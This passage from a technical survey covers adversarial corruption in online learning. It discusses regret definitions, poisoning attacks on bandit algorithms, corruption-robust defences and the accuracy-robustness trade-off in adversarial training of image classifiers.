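The learner cannot distinguish this from an unperturbed game in which arm 1 gives no reward. An algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls a bad arm only about log T times, up to a constant factor, so suppose it pulls arm 1 in 40 of 10,000 rounds. The adversary's changes add up to 40. In the other 9,960 rounds, the learner pulls arm 2 and loses 0.5 more than it needed to, for a true regret of 4,980. As T grows, the changes total about log T, while true regret stays near 0.5T.

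The perturbed regret depends on arm 1's perturbed loss in the rounds when the learner didn't pull it. We can apply the adversary's rule to those rounds as well, or leave the rewards of unpulled arms unchanged.

| Perturbed loss of arm 1 | Learner's total | Arm 1's total | Arm 2's total | R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 5,020 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 1 when pulled, 0 otherwise | 5,020 | 40 | 5,000 | 4,980 |

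If the rule applies to every round, arm 2 is the best fixed action and the learner has almost matched it. If the adversary leaves the rewards of unpulled arms unchanged, arm 1 is the best fixed action. In that case, the adversary has added 40 to both the learner's total and arm 1's, so perturbed regret equals true regret.

Both rows satisfy the bound |R − R̃| ≤ 2C, where C adds up the largest change to any action's loss in each round, including actions the learner didn't take. Under the first definition, arm 1's loss changes by 1 in every round, so C is 10,000 and the bound is 20,000, while the regrets differ by 4,960. Under the second, C is 40, the total amount by which the adversary changed rewards, so the bound is 80, and the regrets are equal. The bound appears to fail only if one combines the perturbed regret from the first row with C from the second.

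Wang and colleagues remark that the two regrets differ by at most 2C, where their C counts only the changes the adversary actually made. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar remark. Both are right if the rewards of unpulled arms stay unchanged, but not if the adversary's rule applies to those rewards too.

### Planned changes and actual changes

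To keep the two totals apart, let C still be the planned total, Σ max_x |a_t(x)|, and let

C_made = Σ |a_t(x_t)|

be the total of the changes to the actions the learner took. C_made is never larger than C, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point out. In the example, the plan to change arm 1 in every round has C = 10,000 and C_made = 40.

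Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that choosing whether the adversary moves before or after the learner is equivalent to choosing how to count the adversary's changes. An adversary that moves second could write down in advance what it would do to each action, then carry out the part that applies to the action chosen. It has no more power than an adversary that moves first, except that only the change it carries out counts. A bound in terms of C_made therefore covers an adversary that sees the action, while a bound in terms of C covers one that doesn't.

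The distinction matters only for learners that randomise. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that moves first can predict the action and plan to change only that action's loss, so C equals C_made. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that deterministic algorithms for linear bandits cannot achieve the lower regret that randomised algorithms can when the adversary moves first.

### Attacks on bandit algorithms

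*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who wants the learner to keep pulling a particular inferior arm, the target. The rewards are random with fixed means. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm and sees each action and its reward, but doesn't know the means. It may change any one reward by any amount.

The analysis covers two popular algorithms. ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and occasionally a random one. UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean. With high probability, the attacker can make either algorithm pull the target arm in all but a vanishing fraction of the T rounds, with changes that total only about log T.

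The attack needs little total perturbation because it makes the other arms look bad, and a learner rarely returns to an arm that looks bad. Making the target look better instead would take a total perturbation proportional to T, since the learner would pull the target, and the attacker would have to perturb its reward, in nearly every round. In one simulation with 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In another with 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the target in all but two rounds under attack and 156 times without it.

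*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the total perturbation needed to attack UCB to about √(log T) and proves that it can't be much lower. For T = 10 million rounds, log T is about 16 and √(log T) is about 4. Attacking ε-greedy still takes a total perturbation of order log T, because ε-greedy keeps trying arms at random and the attacker has to respond. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) gives an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses.

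These algorithms assume random rewards that have not been tampered with, so their weakness is perhaps unsurprising. EXP3 makes no such assumption, but *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that a similar attack works against every no-regret bandit algorithm, including EXP3. The paper assumes that the learner's regret is at most of order T^α for some α between 1/2 and 1, and that the true losses are fixed in advance. The attacker knows α but not the algorithm or the future losses, and it must keep the perturbed losses between 0 and 1.

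If the target's true loss is always at least ρ below 1, the learner pulls the target in all but about T^α/ρ rounds on average, and the expected cost is of the same order. This follows from the learner's own regret guarantee. The attacker perturbs the losses so that each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to perturbed regret, so a learner whose perturbed regret is at most 100 can pull other arms at most 100/ρ times. An algorithm with a better regret bound can therefore be attacked at lower expected cost.

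One of Ma and Zhou's experiments uses the same two arms as the example above. Over a million rounds, EXP3 pulled the worse arm about 985,000 times under attack, compared with 14,500 times without it. The attack changed the observed loss by an average of about 0.015 per round and caused a true regret of about 492,500.

When the target's loss can be as high as 1, the attacker also has to make the target look slightly better, and the guarantee weakens to T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for a learner with regret of order √T. Any attack that works on every algorithm with regret of order T^α needs a total perturbation of at least order T^α, so the first result is the best possible up to a constant, while the second may not be.

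Ma and Zhou also point out that low true regret would not stop every attack of this kind. Suppose arm 1 has a loss of 0.99 and arm 2 a loss of 1 in each of T = 10,000 rounds. A learner that always pulls arm 2, as the seller of product 2 wants, has a regret of only 100, which equals √T and is within the usual guarantees.

### Why low regret on clean data leaves the learner exposed

A learner could protect itself by returning to bad-looking arms more often, in case the bad results are false. But this raises its regret when nobody is attacking.

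In the two-arm example, suppose the learner keeps its regret below R₀ on clean data. If arm 1's true reward is 0 and arm 2's is 0.5, each pull of arm 1 adds 0.5 to its regret, so the learner pulls arm 1 fewer than 2R₀ times. Now suppose arm 1's true reward is 1, but the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner observes the same rewards and makes the same choices, so a budget of C_made = 2R₀ is enough for the whole game. With R₀ = 100 and 10,000 rounds, a budget of 200 causes a true regret of at least 4,900.

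Bogunovic and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear bandits, also with a budget of twice the clean regret. The result means that a learner with clean regret of order √T can't also guarantee sublinear true regret against every budget of order √T. A learner that knows the budget can avoid the problem by pulling arm 1 often enough to exhaust the budget, but it then has higher regret even if no attack takes place.

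### Defences for a list of arms

Wang and colleagues start from active arm elimination, which permanently drops arms that look bad. After n pulls of an arm, an adversary can have shifted its average reward by at most C_made/n. Their version of the algorithm adds this amount to the usual margin for random error before it drops any arm. Lykouris and colleagues had used the same idea against an adversary that acts before the learner chooses.

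Suppose the learner knows the budget is 100, and the adversary spends it all on the first 100 pulls of arm 1. After 200 pulls, arm 1's average has recovered to 0.5. With 10,000 rounds and the settings from the analysis, the learner drops arm 2 after about 1,200 pulls of each arm. Its true regret is about 600, compared with 4,980 for the learner that gave up on arm 1.

For N arms, the algorithm's true regret is of order Σ_x (log T)/Δ_x + N C_made, where the sum is over the inferior arms and Δ_x is the gap for arm x. A variant has regret of order √(NT log T) + N C_made regardless of the gaps. When the adversary acts before the learner chooses, true regret need only grow in proportion to C, without the factor N.

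No algorithm can remove this factor when the adversary moves second. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.1, the others give 0, and the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm. Each false report uses 0.1 of the adversary's budget, so a budget of 100 hides 1,000 pulls. After 5,000 rounds, at least half the arms have been pulled at most 1,000 times each. If the good arm is among them, the learner has missed a reward of 0.1 in at least 4,000 rounds, for a regret of at least 400. An adversary that moved first would have to use 0.1 of its budget in every round, so the same budget would last only 1,000 rounds and cause a regret of about 90.

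If the learner doesn't know the budget, it can't choose the right allowance for attacks. Wang and colleagues divide the game into phases that double in length, and use a smaller allowance in later phases. If the allowance becomes too small, the learner may drop the best arm, but an arm nearly as good remains. The regret is of order √(NT) + N C_made², ignoring logarithms. For ten arms, a million rounds and C_made = 100, this is about 103,000, compared with about 4,200 when the learner knows the budget.

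A learner can tolerate larger unknown budgets if it accepts more regret on clean data. Wang and colleagues run several copies of their algorithm, each with a different assumed budget, and use another bandit algorithm to choose among them. One version has expected regret of order √(N C_made) T^(2/3). For a fixed number of arms, this regret is sublinear when the budget grows more slowly than T^(2/3), compared with √T for the phased algorithm.

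These results assume random true rewards. When an adversary instead fixes the losses in advance and the learner knows the budget, Yang and colleagues achieve regret of order √(NT log N) + N C_made log T, according to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026). *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that Yang and colleagues also proved a separation between learners that know the budget and those that don't.

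### Defences for linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action has d numerical attributes, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, but from each observation it learns something about every action that shares those attributes. A shop with 1,000 advertisements has far less to learn if it describes them by ten attributes than if it treats them as unrelated arms. The damage from an attack also depends mainly on the number of attributes.

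The table gives true regret when the adversary moves second, without constants or most logarithms.

| Problem | Known budget | Unknown budget |
|---|---|---|
| N unrelated arms, random rewards (Wang and colleagues) | √(NT) + N C_made | √(NT) + N C_made² |
| Linear, fixed list of N actions, random rewards (Bogunovic and colleagues) | √(dT log N) + d^(3/2) C_made | The same plus C_made², for C_made up to about √T/d |
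| Linear, options change each round, random rewards (He and colleagues) | d√T + d C_made | d√T if C_made is at most √T |
| Linear, adversarial rewards, N actions (Di and Gu) | √(dT log N) + d C_made | No bound |

When the adversary acts after the learner's choice, the corruption term must be at least of order d C_made, where d is the number of attributes. If the adversary moves first, Liu and colleagues can reduce the term to √d C. With 25 attributes, the factor is then 5 instead of 25.

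He et al. estimate the weights by regression, but count an observation less when the learner knows little about that combination of attributes. A false reward would otherwise do the most harm there, because few earlier observations contradict it. When the budget is unknown, their algorithm assumes it is √T. If the attack is larger than that, regret may be linear. By the argument about clean regret, no algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean data can avoid this.

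Adversarial losses are harder because the usual algorithms, like EXP3, divide each observed loss by the probability of the action. If the learner takes an action with probability 0.01, a change to its observed loss shifts the estimate by 100 times as much. An adversary that moves first can't exploit this, because it must use some of its perturbation budget in every round, while the learner takes the action in only one round in a hundred. An adversary that moves second can change the loss only in the rounds when the learner takes that action.

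Liu and colleagues' method for avoiding such large multipliers had regret of order √(d³T) + d C_made. With ten attributes (d = 10) and 10,000 rounds (T = 10,000), the first term is about 3,160. Di and Gu's algorithm limits how strongly each action's observations can affect the estimates, whatever the action's probability. This reduces the first term to d√T, or 1,000 in the same example, even when there are infinitely many actions. To handle infinitely many actions, the algorithm replaces them with a very long finite list, which makes it too slow to run when d is large. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same regret remains an open problem.

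Clicks don't quite fit a linear model, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) passes the weighted sum through a curve that keeps the mean reward within its limits. The paper's algorithm needs a known budget and has a corruption term of order dκ C_made, where κ is the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. If nearly all ads have click rates close to zero, the curve is almost flat there and κ can be very large. The paper's lower bound doesn't contain κ, so a better algorithm may exist.

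### When adversarial training anticipates the learner

The adversary also moves second in adversarial training, because each step computes perturbations against the current model. The learner has full information here, but it can still lose its regret guarantee.

*Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017, revised 2021) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. Both can adapt to everything that happened in earlier rounds, but only an anticipatory adversary can also respond to the learner's random draw in the current round. A learner is called weak if it has sublinear regret against non-anticipatory adversaries, and strong if it also has sublinear regret against anticipatory ones.

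Hedge can be either, depending on how the learner uses the weights. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. If Hedge follows a forecaster drawn at random, an anticipatory adversary waits for the draw and picks the opposite outcome. The learner is wrong in every round, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000.

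Hedge can instead predict the weighted average of the two forecasts. Because the loss is convex, the loss of this prediction is at most the weighted average of the two forecasters' losses, so Hedge's bound limits regret to about 59. This version is a strong learner because it makes no random draw for the adversary to see. It avoids the linear regret of deterministic learners that must choose one of two actions, because it can predict a value between the two forecasts.

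The two-armed bandit shows the same difference. If the adversary changes arm 1's reward in every round, the perturbed losses don't depend on the learner's draw, so EXP3's guarantee applies. If the adversary changes the reward only when the learner pulls that arm, the perturbed losses depend on the draw and the guarantee fails. This is why perturbed regret could be 20 under one definition and 4,980 under the other.

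Pokutta and Xu suggest, as a rule of thumb, that deterministic algorithms with guarantees against adversarial losses, such as online gradient descent, are strong learners, and that algorithms that need randomness, such as follow the perturbed leader, are weak. They also give a counterexample to a method published by Ben-Tal and colleagues that does not account for this difference.

The method searches for a decision x with a high payoff even under the worst value of an uncertain quantity u. One player uses follow the perturbed leader to look for harmful values of u. The other sees each u and answers with the best x for it. The method then averages these answers. According to the published theorem, the average should do almost as well in the worst case as the answers did in their individual rounds.

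In Pokutta and Xu's example, every answer has a payoff of at least 1 against the u it responds to. But the average of the answers has a worst-case payoff of −0.2 or less, while the best possible decision guarantees a payoff of 0. The theorem fails because the second player responds to the first player's random draw, and follow the perturbed leader has no guarantee against such an opponent.

Pokutta and Xu offer two fixes. In the first, both players choose at the same time, using only information from earlier rounds, and weak learners are enough. In the second, one player still responds to the other's current choice, but the player it responds to must be a strong learner. In both cases, if the loss is convex in the decision, the averaged decision approaches the best worst-case result as the number of rounds grows.

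The training method from Attias and colleagues already avoids the problem because the learner responds to all of the simulated adversary's weights rather than to one randomly drawn corruption.

Ordinary adversarial training of a neural network has no such guarantee. Gradient descent is a strong learner when the loss is convex, but a network's loss is not convex in its weights. Averaging the weights of several networks may also give a network that performs worse than any of them. Pokutta and Xu show that the learner does not need convexity if it can choose its decision at random, but the adversary must then choose its perturbation before the learner draws that decision.

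## Whether one predictor can do well on both losses

Some attacks prevent any learner from keeping both regrets small, even one that knows all the losses in advance. Suppose action A has a true loss of 0 in every round and action B has a true loss of 1/2. The adversary raises A's loss to 1 and leaves B's unchanged. A learner that plays A with probability p then has expected regrets of

R = (1 − p)T/2 and R̃ = pT/2.

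These always add up to T/2, so over 10,000 rounds at least one of them is 2,500 or more. Changing p during the game doesn't help, because either action adds 1/2 to the sum in every round.

When the losses are the same in every round, a learner's regret on each loss, true or perturbed, is a weighted average of the regrets of the actions it plays. Both regrets can therefore be small only if some action is close to the best on both total losses. Such an action exists when attacks are dispersed, because they add little to the loss of x*, but it need not exist when the adversary attacks A in every round.

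An action can do well on both losses without being the best on either. Suppose there is also an action C with a true loss of 0.1 and a perturbed loss of 0.6. Always playing C gives a regret of 0.1T on each loss, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Both regrets still grow in proportion to T, but C is a much better compromise than any mixture of A and B. A neural network can represent very many classifiers, so one of them might be an even better compromise.

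### When accuracy and robustness conflict

An image classifier's natural error is its average zero-one loss on unaltered images, and its robust error is its average robust loss. If we take the robust loss as the perturbed loss, a classifier does well on both losses when both errors are low. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some problems no classifier can have both low natural error and low robust error.

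In their model, the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability, say, 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as y. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03y. Each one matches the sign of y only 51% of the time, but their average matches it 99.87% of the time, because averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.01.

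If the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06, it moves each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label, so their mean becomes −0.03y. A classifier that relies on their average is right only 0.13% of the time under this attack. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

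A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature still cannot do well on both losses. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The table shows how often each combination occurs. In it, the weak features "indicate" the label whose distribution they follow.

| Features that indicate the correct label | Unaltered inputs | Attacked inputs |
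|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 95% | 0% |
| Strong only | 0% | 95% |
| Weak only | 5% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 5% |

Let s be how often the classifier sides with the strong feature when the two kinds disagree, and let v be how often it contradicts both when they agree. Then

natural error = 0.95v + 0.05s,

accuracy under attack = 0.95s + 0.05v.

Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times the natural error. A classifier with a natural error of 1% can follow the strong feature in at most 20% of disagreements, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. With a natural error of 4%, the limit is 76%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability r, the factor is r/(1 − r).

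The result depends on assuming that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the adversary can reverse all the others. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and make no errors on perturbed or unperturbed inputs. If the adversary could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. More data would not help in their model, because the bound applies to every classifier.

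Even so, the conflict in this example is mild. The strong-feature classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy, and it makes only about 490 more errors than the weak-feature one on 10,000 unaltered inputs. By comparison, always playing B in the game with A and B gives a true regret of 5,000.

The trade-off seems larger on real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. Training on an equal mixture of original and attacked images fell in between, at 84.7% and 37.6%. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues attribute the conflict to features of real images that are useful for classification but sensitive to small perturbations, like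 the weak features in the model.

### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

One objection, associated with *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), is that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if the classes are well separated. Suppose the adversary can change each number in an image by up to ε, and every dog image differs from every cat image by more than 2ε in at least one number. Then no altered image can be within ε of both a dog image and a cat image. A classifier that gives each image the label of the originals within ε of it makes no errors, with or without an attack. The model of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, since an input whose features disagree could have come from either label.

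Separation guarantees that a good classifier exists, but the learner must also have that classifier among its actions and be able to find it. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's proposal that robust training loses accuracy because the available classifiers are too simple. Finding the right classifier can also be hard. In the threshold game, the adversary could force a mistake in every round even though inputs with different labels were more than 2γ apart.

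More data can make a good classifier easier to find. Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem in which robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, but a learner with unlimited data can achieve both. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that, in a similar model with d features, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is about 55, but the constant is unknown and real images are much more complicated than this model.

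However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for some data distributions, adversarial training leaves a fixed shortfall in natural accuracy even with unlimited data. The proof is for a simplified version of the networks used in language models.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

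robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an adversary to cause a mistake.

This is the equation l̃ = l + a, averaged over inputs. If the classifier gets the original image wrong, then l = l̃ = 1 and a = 0. If it gets the original right but some permitted change makes it misclassify the image, then l = 0 and l̃ = a = 1. If it gets the original right and no permitted change makes it misclassify the image, all three are 0. The attack function a is never negative here, because the permitted versions include the original. The boundary error is the average of a when the adversary attacks each classifier separately.

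Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two goals conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between successive intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 1 because the adversary can move every input into a neighbouring interval. For a classifier that always predicts the same label, both errors are 1/2. A and B in the opening example have these same losses.

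Their training method, TRADES, looks for a compromise by minimising the average of

L(h(u), y) + ω max over u′ in S(u) of L(h(u), h(u′)),

where L is a smooth measure of disagreement and ω is a weight, which they write as 1/λ. The first term compares the prediction on the original image with the correct label, and so stands in for natural error. The second stands in for boundary error and compares the predictions on the original and altered images. Reducing it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. It doesn't use the correct label, so TRADES can also train on unlabelled images.

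With the exact errors in place of the smooth losses, the objective for one image would be

l + ωa = (1 − ω)l + ωl̃.

A weight of 0 gives the true loss, a weight of 1 gives the perturbed loss, and a weight in between gives a weighted average of the two. With a weight above 1, minimizing the loss can raise the robust error in order to lower the boundary error. In the alternating example, a very large weight leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer. This interpretation doesn't carry over directly to the smooth losses, because their scales differ from those of the errors they replace. Zhang and colleagues use weights of 1 and 6 in most of their experiments.

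The table shows how the weight affects a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step attack. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Weight ω | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

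Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers natural accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

A better training method can also improve both accuracies. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 classified 88.6% of unaltered images and 49.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Giving unaltered images more weight does not always reduce robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests training that mixes unaltered images with attacks of several sizes. Doubling the sampling weight on unaltered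 images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% without an attack, and from 43.5% to 44.9% under attacks of size 8/255. On a larger network, the same change raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on attacked images by 1.6 points.

### Recent evidence

Robust classifiers still make more errors on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The perturbation limits were the usual 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from an older training recipe, which may explain this small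 difference.

The gap is larger when the comparison is with the best ordinary model of any design, which correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On 10,000 such images, RobustBench's leading classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, would make about 580 more errors than that model, a true regret of about 0.06 per round.

Newer training methods have brought modest improvements. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the training attack on images close to the decision boundary hardly changed robust accuracy, and that a suitably small attack on them improved natural accuracy. Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on these images and adds a term that encourages consistent predictions. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The last column uses AutoAttack.

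| Network | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT beats ordinary adversarial training on both measures with either network, but by at most 1.2 points. With either method, the large network does about four points better than the small one on both measures.

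Fast methods, which compute each training attack in a single step, have more room for improvement. *SORA* (2026) reports 57.3% natural accuracy and 18.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An earlier fast method, N-FGSM, reached 49.4% and 15.5%.

Other comparisons suggest that larger models do better on both losses. Among the four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, the two with nearly 200 million parameters beat the two with fewer than 90 million on both unaltered and attacked images, though their training also differed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. Its attacks included random noise and masks over parts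 of the image, but not the gradient-based attacks used in the other tests.

The most encouraging result comes from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It describes an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images without training on the specific classes. Most earlier robust versions started from an ordinary CLIP model and added a short period of adversarial training. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images from the start, using a collection of about a billion images. Their model, ΔCLIP, correctly classifies 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet images and 60.0% of those attacked at a limit of 4/255, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's ordinary CLIP.

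The difference of 1.8 points may understate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because ΔCLIP is a larger model with different training data. The comparison also depends on the test. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult, ΔCLIP gets 46.1% of unaltered images right and OpenAI's model gets 77.5%. But OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on another collection, gets 46.5%, so the training data may account for much of that gap. On sketches, ΔCLIP gets 68.3% right and OpenAI's model gets 61.0%.

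Scale probably can't remove the conflict altogether. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits curves to many training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People scored about the same in the paper's small test, because about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Part of the remaining robust error therefore comes from counting the original label as correct after the attack has changed what people see. With current methods, matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the paper used for its best classifier.

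### Minimising a weighted sum online

An online learner can use the same weighted objective as TRADES. In each round it computes

(1 − ω)l_t(x) + ωl̃_t(x)

for every action x, with ω between 0 and 1, and runs Hedge on the result. This weighted loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hedge's usual bound applies. If R(x) and R̃(x) are the regrets of always playing x, then for every action x

(1 − ω)R + ωR̃ ≤ √(T log N / 2) + (1 − ω)R(x) + ωR̃(x).

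The learner therefore does nearly as well as the best fixed action on the weighted total of the two losses. With actions A, B and C, 10,000 rounds and ω = 1/2, always playing C makes both regrets 1,000, and the Hedge term is 74, so the average of the learner's two regrets is at most 1,074.

If no action is a good compromise, the guarantee barely constrains the two regrets separately. With only A and B and ω = 1/2, both actions have a weighted loss of 1/2 in every round, so every learner has zero weighted regret, however it trades the true loss against the perturbed loss. With a smaller ω, Hedge moves towards A and its perturbed regret approaches T/2, while with a larger ω, it moves towards B and its true regret approaches T/2.

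When the losses change over time, a low weighted regret can also result from a high true regret and a negative perturbed regret. In the 100-round example, the learner that knew which rounds the adversary would attack had R = 18 and R̃ = −12, which average to 3. If neither regret is negative, each is at most the right-hand side of the bound divided by its weight, which is 2,148 in the example with C.

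Mixing actions can be better than choosing a single compromise action. An action with a true loss of 0.3 and a perturbed loss of 0.8 would give a regret of 0.3T on each loss, while tossing a coin between A and B gives 0.25T on each. Something similar works for image classifiers. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest natural accuracy (95.2%) of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

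The bound also applies to the learner's whole sequence of choices, not to the last classifier it trains. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, analyse adversarial training as an online problem and bound the final classifier's robust error. Their bound is the sum of the average loss on images attacked for the previous version of the classifier and a penalty that grows as the attacks change between versions.

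To compute the weighted loss, the learner needs feedback on both losses. Suppose it observes only that A's perturbed loss is 1. Without further assumptions, A's true loss could be anything from 0 to 1, so the learner can't calculate the weighted loss unless ω = 1. The learners that Balcan and colleagues and Amir and colleagues study are in this position. Attias and colleagues give their learner the original training inputs and every permitted corruption of those inputs, so it can compute both losses. TRADES can estimate both because it starts with the original images and creates the attacks itself. A deployed spam filter usually can't, because it receives only the altered message.

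The learner can get the missing feedback from occasional checks. Suppose it can discover every action's true loss in a random 10% of rounds. It multiplies each true loss it discovers by ten and enters 0 in the other rounds, which gives the right average as long as the true losses don't depend on which rounds it checks. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, a version of Hedge's bound based on squared losses limits the weighted regret to about 372 more than that of the best fixed compromise. If the learner checks every round, the same formula gives 118, about a third as much.
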